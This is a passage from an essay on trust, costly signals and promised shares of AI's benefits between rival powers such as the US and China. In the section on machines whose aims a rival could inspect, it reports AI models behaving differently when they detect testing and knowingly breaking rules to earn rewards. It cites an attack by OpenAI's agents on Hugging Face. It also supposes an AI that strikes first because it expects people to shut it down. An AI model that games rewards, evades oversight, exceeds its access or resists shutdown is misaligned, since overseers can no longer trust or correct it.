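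| Initial trust | First-round stakes, as a percentage of the second |
|---|---|
| 30% | 60% to 150% |
| 20% | 40% to 67% |
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
| 5% | 10% to 11% |

Some first step therefore works no matter how little the two sides trust each other, which is Kydd's main point against the offensive realists. But the range of first steps that work becomes very narrow when trust is low, and two governments that disagreed slightly about the stakes could easily miss it.

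Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd's theory predicts, players with peaceful incentives identified each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, and even the clearest signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust was also a far greater obstacle than in the theory. The players weren't heads of government, but leaders of rival great powers would probably not find trust easier.

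Kydd doesn't think mistrust is usually a mistake. In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he shows that two rational security seekers can fall into a needless spiral, but that spirals are far more likely to involve a state that really is expansionist. He reads the early Cold War this way, with a fairly trusting United States facing a Soviet Union that may well have wanted to expand.

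He explains the end of the Cold War through costly signals. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. An expansionist would have needed those divisions. A series of such steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans that the Soviet Union was not expansionist.

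### Giving up part of a share

When resources are abundant, satiable powers seem to have an ideal signal, since they can give away resources they would hardly miss. Suppose A and B have each been promised 5,000 of 10,000 units. B might attack out of fear and leave A with one unit, but A can remove this danger by offering to give up 1,000 of its own units. The table shows how likely the attack must be before the offer is worth making.

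| A's utility function | Risk of attack that justifies giving up 1,000 units |
|---|---|
| Linear | 20% |
| Square root | 11% |
| Logarithmic | 2.6% |
| Bounded | 0.005% |

If the risk is 1%, only the bounded actor makes the offer, so B can infer that it is dealing with a bounded actor, whereas at 25% all four actors would make the offer and B learns nothing from it. The offer is therefore most informative when relations are already fairly good.

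The calculation assumes that A will keep the deal, but suppose A is a linear expansionist planning a surprise attack. If the offer makes B relax, A's chance of taking everything rises to 60%. Attacking then gives A 6,000 units on average, compared with 5,000 from keeping the peace and its original share. The 1,000 units A promised to give up don't lower that average, since A will take them back if it wins. B should expect this and ignore the offer.

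To be convincing, A has to give up something it would need for the attack. If it dismantled enough launchers to cut its chance of success against even a relaxed rival to 40%, attacking would be worth only 4,000 units. An expansionist A would then do better to keep its launchers and its 5,000 units. A satiable A loses almost nothing by scrapping the launchers, as long as it doesn't need them to defend itself.

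That condition is hard to meet, because the machines that guard A's asteroids may also be able to seize B's. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If A could protect itself with shields or dispersed factories that were useless for conquest, it could keep those and scrap the rest. Glaser similarly suggests that a state can invest in weapons that mainly defend, or pass up an easy chance to expand.

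A can also strengthen B's defences without weakening its own. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a government that expects its missiles to survive an attack need not hurry to fire them. A satiable power could likewise give its rival early-warning telescopes or the designs for a good shield. An expansionist would hate to do this, since it would be protecting its intended victim. But B might turn out to be the expansionist and use the shield to attack in safety. Handing over resources is riskier still, because B could turn them into weapons.

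The size of the future also makes ordinary sacrifices less convincing. In the two-round game, when trust is 20%, the first round has to be worth at least 40% as much as the second for a sacrifice in it to be convincing. To a patient power that wants as many stars as possible, nothing on Earth is worth 40% of a galaxy. Such a power could give up a province, pay an enormous sum or disband an army, and still come out far ahead if this lulled its rival for long enough. Gorbachev's withdrawals were convincing partly because Europe was the main prize. A government that cares only about the next few decades would give up as much as he did by making similar gestures, so they would still be some evidence of its intentions.

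Schelling recommended breaking a large exchange into small ones. Jervis thinks international politics usually works this way, and that there would be many more wars among contented states if it did not. But this approach has the same weakness, because a rival waiting for one enormous prize would behave perfectly at every step before it.

### Rivals that change

Even if A correctly concludes that B can be satisfied, that may not stay true. Jervis compares states to the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt, who could all eat well if they trusted each other, and lists this first among the additional difficulties that states face. Leaders can't bind their successors, values shift, and new opportunities arise. Gorbachev signaled his own intentions accurately, but Russia under Putin invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

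Suppose each power changes its leader every eight years, and each new leader has a 5% chance of being an expansionist. Over a century, with 12 changes of leader on each side, there is a 46% chance that B will have at least one expansionist leader, and a 71% chance that A or B will. Over a thousand years, at least one is almost certain. A long reflection therefore cannot rely on anyone's present character, especially if reflecting changes what people want.

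Fear of B's future leaders can be enough to make A strike while it still can. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that people within a country want different things, and that a country's preferences can change. Extremists on either side may dislike an agreement and stir up trouble to frighten the other side's leader. That leader then arms, which makes the extremists look right in their own country.

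Giving up the means of attack protects against these changes better than good intentions do. If a fleet of launchers takes ten years to rebuild, a more ambitious new leader has to spend those years building in view of his rival. Jervis accepts that even perfect inspection cannot rule out later aggression, but says it gives warning, and that a state with enough warning need not arm against every possible future. The warning may be too short if automated factories can rebuild the fleet in a month.

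### Machines whose aims a rival could inspect

Advanced AI might offer a more direct answer. B can't directly check what A's president intends, but if A put its launchers under the control of an AI system, B's engineers could in principle examine the system and check that it would never attack first. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that AI might let countries make binding commitments, though they see it as helping threats as well as cooperation. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, only one side would need to become transparent in this way.

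Nobody can yet read an AI system's aims reliably. Most present systems learn partly from rewards for behaving as their trainers want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues explain. Watching a system doesn't reliably reveal its aims either, because leading models can often tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes behave differently when they can. Rendall and colleagues say there is already evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to earn rewards, and cite the investigations into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A rival with less access to a system than its developers have will find its aims even harder to determine.

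Checking whether a project exists is easier than checking what it is for. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and be largely separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspection has worked in the past under these conditions. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about measuring AI, since tests of what systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Both could be right, because inspectors might notice an enormous new data centre and still not know how dangerous the system inside it was. Inspection is also risky, because a power that lets foreign engineers study its best system may be teaching them how to copy or sabotage it.

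No one could be sure whether an AI system with its own aims could be satisfied, either. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma between people and machines, in which people fear that the AI will gain power over them and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might attack first even if both would rather cooperate. But an AI that faithfully served its government would carry out that government's ambitions, so B would still need to know who could give the AI orders.

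B would also need to know whether A could change the system later. A system that A could never alter would reassure B most, but if A fixed all its aims this way, it could no longer reconsider any of them. A could instead fix only the rule against attacking first and leave its other aims open. B's inspectors would then have to confirm that the system contained the rule, that A had no second fleet outside the system's control, and that A could not replace the system before B noticed.

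## Promised shares and the conduct of governments and AI developers

Every argument for restraint depends on a power being able to count on its share. So far people have mostly offered such shares on paper, and some offers would be more reliable than others. Whoever pays an income can stop paying it. Stock in an AI company is a legal claim on its profits, but the government with jurisdiction over the company can cancel that claim. A power can count on either only if it can enforce the promise, or at least defend itself if someone breaks it.

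### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out an unusually detailed promise to share income. An AI company would commit, before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, to give away a large part of them if they came. The amount would depend on how the company's profits compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket.

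| Profits as a share of world output | Part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit, which would give eight billion people $61 each.

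World output now exceeds $110 trillion, so payments would start at annual profits of a little over $110 billion. A few of the largest technology companies already earn that much, but they would owe very little at that level. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments to show that signatories were sincere and to test whether the clause worked.

The brackets are fractions of world output, so if output and profits both grew a thousandfold, the donation would too, unlike a fixed payment. But the $488 billion is less than 0.2% of world output. Even if one company's profits reached half of world output, it would give away about 22% of output, and China, with 17% of the world's people, would get under 4% if everyone received the same amount. A power with logarithmic utility that could count on only that share should fight for the whole if its chance of winning were above 64%, assuming the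 whole is 10,000 units and a defeated power keeps one.

A company might sign because the promise costs little while success is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. On the same assumptions, the expected cost for a company with an even chance would be $32 billion. They think American law would let directors sign, since courts judge a decision by its value when it was made. Stock options, too, can become worth far more than when they were granted. In 2005 Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion.

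One objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better. But a tax needs a political majority and usually benefits only the country that collects it, while a company can sign the clause on its own and pay people anywhere. They hope such payments would make countries compete less fiercely. Another objection is that companies would evade the clause through loopholes, creative accounting or plain refusal. Careful drafting might close the loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause probably can't stop a company determined to break it.

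For rival powers, the more serious difficulty is that the company's own government could forbid the payments. Washington could do this if it decided that paying China threatened national security, even if the company had made its promise sincerely.

OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can change as large profits become more likely. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any profit above investors' caps was to go to its nonprofit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the caps, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rose enough. The nonprofit may do better under the new arrangement if profits are modest, but the old one would have given it nearly all the profit if the company came to earn a large part of world output.

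### Shares between states

A government could make such promises itself. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three things a leading country could share: the means of building AI, such as computing power; access to finished systems; and money, from company profits or taxes. In return, recipients might have to follow safety rules. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could also use the benefits to push weaker ones into policies they don't want. Access is especially easy to withdraw because whoever runs the system can switch it off.

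Countries with no advanced AI have little to offer in exchange. Even so, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because human rights require it and partly because inventors build on knowledge that belongs to all. They distinguish this from a right to help govern the technology. They accept that the argument from human rights weakens once people have what they need, so it supports a decent minimum rather than a fixed share of a growing total.

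Most proposals ask for something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed international body that would certify countries whose AI rules met its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that joined would give up some freedom to write its own rules in exchange for access to markets. That access would give it a chance to earn income, but not a share of anything.

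Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by MacAskill, proposes that the United States, its closest allies and the countries that make essential chip equipment build AGI together, on the model of Intelsat, the organisation countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites jointly. Countries outside the project would have to stop training the most advanced models. In return, they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's systems, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10% of the project's equity set aside for them. The project would divide half of that 10% equally among these countries and half by population.

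China's share would be about 1% of the project. In Moorhouse's model, a power with logarithmic values would accept exactly that share in place of an even chance of winning everything. If it thought it had only a 20% chance of winning, it should take the 1% as long as it thought the promise was at least 40% likely to hold. A power with linear values would refuse, because it values a 20% chance of everything 20 times as much as a guaranteed 1%.

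China would have little power to protect that 1%. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Each founding member could shut down the project's data centres and would hold a separate piece of its encrypted models, so that the United States couldn't simply take over. But China wouldn't be a founding member, even if it bought equity and joined. All these terms are also provisional under the draft treaty, and the members would settle permanent ones within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then China would have given up its own frontier models and would be bargaining with people who had far better AI.

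Intelsat is a mildly encouraging precedent because the United States, which began with 61% of the votes, accepted a limit of 40% when a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. But no member could use a satellite network to disarm the others. MacAskill presents the plan as a sketch and expects many of its details to be wrong.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, which looks at what the US government might offer, distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. Money and monitored access leave the balance of power roughly as it was. They would probably not be enough to persuade China to stop its most advanced AI work, because China could end up with nothing if the US broke its word. China might prefer to attack American data centres first.

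The essay suggests offering AI tools that are useful mainly for defence, a say in how the most advanced systems are used, and valuable assets that a country would forfeit if it broke the agreement. China could also halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. The essay also lists energy from space as a possible benefit. Of all the proposals, these come closest to offering a rival a share it could defend. But the essay concedes that they may all fail once one country can break its promises without suffering for it.

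Sharing power is also what a leader would least like to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists joint decisions and benefit-sharing among the disadvantages of a partnership for the United States, which might face deadlock or lose votes. An adversary that was sure of losing a race would have to submit, make a deal, or threaten force. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the country that is behind, rather than the leader, might offer concessions to persuade the other to accept a treaty.

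The two powers could avoid this problem by agreeing that nobody should win yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in halting progress towards superintelligence. They would be the first two members of the agreement's governing council, and each could check the other's compliance by its own means. China would therefore have real power from the start. A halt protects both sides from losing while it lasts, but doesn't by itself settle who gets what afterwards.

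A commenter on Forethought's post about early deals proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, with each guaranteed some influence over its decisions. Neither would then have to trust the other to hand over a promised share. Another commenter replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build it until people knew how to make it safe. The joint system would also be close to a singleton.

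### Abundance for everyone and victory for one side

The heads of AI companies predict abundance and also call for victory over rival powers, sometimes in the same essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that no person, company or country should have too much control over superintelligence. A year earlier, he argued in the Washington Post that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one.

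Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* points out that remarks like this give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. But Amodei also proposed that the coalition share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy, which means a rival could get a share only by giving up its rivalry with the coalition.

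In August 2026 Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published an essay, *The future is for everyone*. Rendall and colleagues quote its call for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The most general promises are in the founding statements of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which give no figures. The first principle in OpenAI's charter is "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind's mission is to make sure that AI benefits everyone.

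The American government mostly promises abundance to Americans. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, predicts a new golden age for them if the United States wins a race for global dominance in AI. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His adviser David Sacks compared the contest with the space race of the 1960s but thought the outcome would matter far more, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*.

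Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for governing AI globally and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That September, at the United Nations, he launched another initiative based on "mutual respect and mutual benefit". It offers exchanges of policy and good practice, but no fixed share of the proceeds. Since 2017 China has also officially aimed to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) suspects that the real purpose of the proposal is to create the organisation itself, since the policies it would promote contain little that is new.

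The American government has partly acted on its talk of winning. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. In May 2025 his administration cancelled a rule limiting exports of AI chips two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, under the Action Plan government agencies are to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set international rules.

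But the American government has also let China buy powerful chips. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. The total could reach about 750,000 chips, and the American government takes a cut of the revenue. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate sharing of AI's benefits from their spread through the market, and these sales are an example of the latter. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing.

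They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. In public, at least, it doesn't talk or behave as though it were, but a secret Chinese project would look the same from outside. They quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people connected with the United States created the story that China is racing almost entirely by themselves.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

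In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to the first proposal. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Altman promised to match the commitment and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Trump responded that the only restraint AI needed was a smart president.

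Two weeks later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

That September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next round due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An earlier meeting in Geneva in 2024 had achieved little. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese had brought diplomats who wanted looser export controls.

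In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would limit the new talks to shared technical dangers and leave out export controls and access to American models. That might make the talks more productive, but it would exclude chips and models, the closest thing to a share that Washington could hand over today. Dennis and colleagues had suggested a different forum for benefit-sharing, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

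Amodei's three steps, the accord and the agreed talks are meant to make AI safer, and none includes a promise to give anyone a share. They could still make a later promise easier to believe. Evaluators working inside a company would know how far ahead it was, and if they could tell a rival government, that government would have less to guess about. So far the companies have invited evaluators in to look for dangers rather than to reassure Beijing.

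### Why nobody has promised more

Powerful actors have offered less so far than we might expect if abundance made sharing as attractive as supporters of this argument think. There are at least four possible reasons. They may not believe the forecasts of explosive growth. They may believe them but not trust anyone to honour a share. They may want to lead for its own sake. Or they may think leading is the safest way to bring abundance to everyone. The table shows how we would expect each kind of actor to behave.

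| The actor | Would it promise income if growth is explosive? | Would it stop frontier work for a secure share? | What would it do once well ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the forecasts | Yes, since it never expects to pay | No, it would lose ordinary profits | Carry on as usual |
| Distrusts promises | Yes, in return for something it can enforce | Yes | Keep going until it feels safe |
| Wants to lead | Perhaps, since a donor can still be first | No | Widen the gap |
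| Thinks its lead is safest for all | Yes | Only if it trusts whoever continues the work | Slow down and share |

Disbelief explains the conduct of governments better than that of companies. A government that expected chips to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to sell hundreds of thousands of them to its main rival. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity than as the start of explosive growth. Companies that commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres must expect a great deal from AI, though they could earn that money back without a thousandfold expansion.

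Distrust would be reasonable whatever the actors believe about growth, because none of the proposals has a dependable way to make a winner hand over the promised share. Distrust explains why a government might refuse a share, but not why a company that expects to win would decline to promise one.

Talk of dominance is the most direct evidence that some leaders want to be first for its own sake, but it is weak evidence, because politicians also talk this way to please voters and companies do so to avoid regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and others trace much of the lobbying about a race with China to the technology industry, which has an obvious interest in it.

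The argument that leading is safest has serious defenders, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build up a lead so that it could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead was secure, that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in making superintelligence safe. Amodei's call to slow down is some evidence that he means what he says about safety. But anyone who is ahead and sincerely plans to share could easily prove it by signing a binding schedule for sharing now, and no leading developer is publicly known to have signed the Windfall Clause. Developers who doubt that AI will bring such abundance should sign too, since they don't expect ever to have to pay. Companies may have held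 back for reasons other than insincerity, such as fear of putting off investors.

A real offer would be the most informative test. Suppose the United States offered China a substantial share in return for halting its frontier work, with inspectors, forfeitable assets and the right to restart if the Americans cheated. China should accept if it only lacked trust, and refuse if it wanted to lead. It would also refuse if it were sceptical of the promised abundance, but then it would sell its claim on the far future for a small trade concession, which an ambitious China would not. As far as outsiders know, neither government has made the other such an offer, so their conduct so far can't show whether they are afraid or ambitious.

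Smaller signs might come sooner. The forecasts a finance ministry uses in its own budget show better than its government's speeches whether that government expects explosive growth. Another sign is whether a developer with a widening lead slows down to test its systems. If a government minded a rival's new cancer drug as much as the rival's new missile shield, that would show it cared about more than its own safety.
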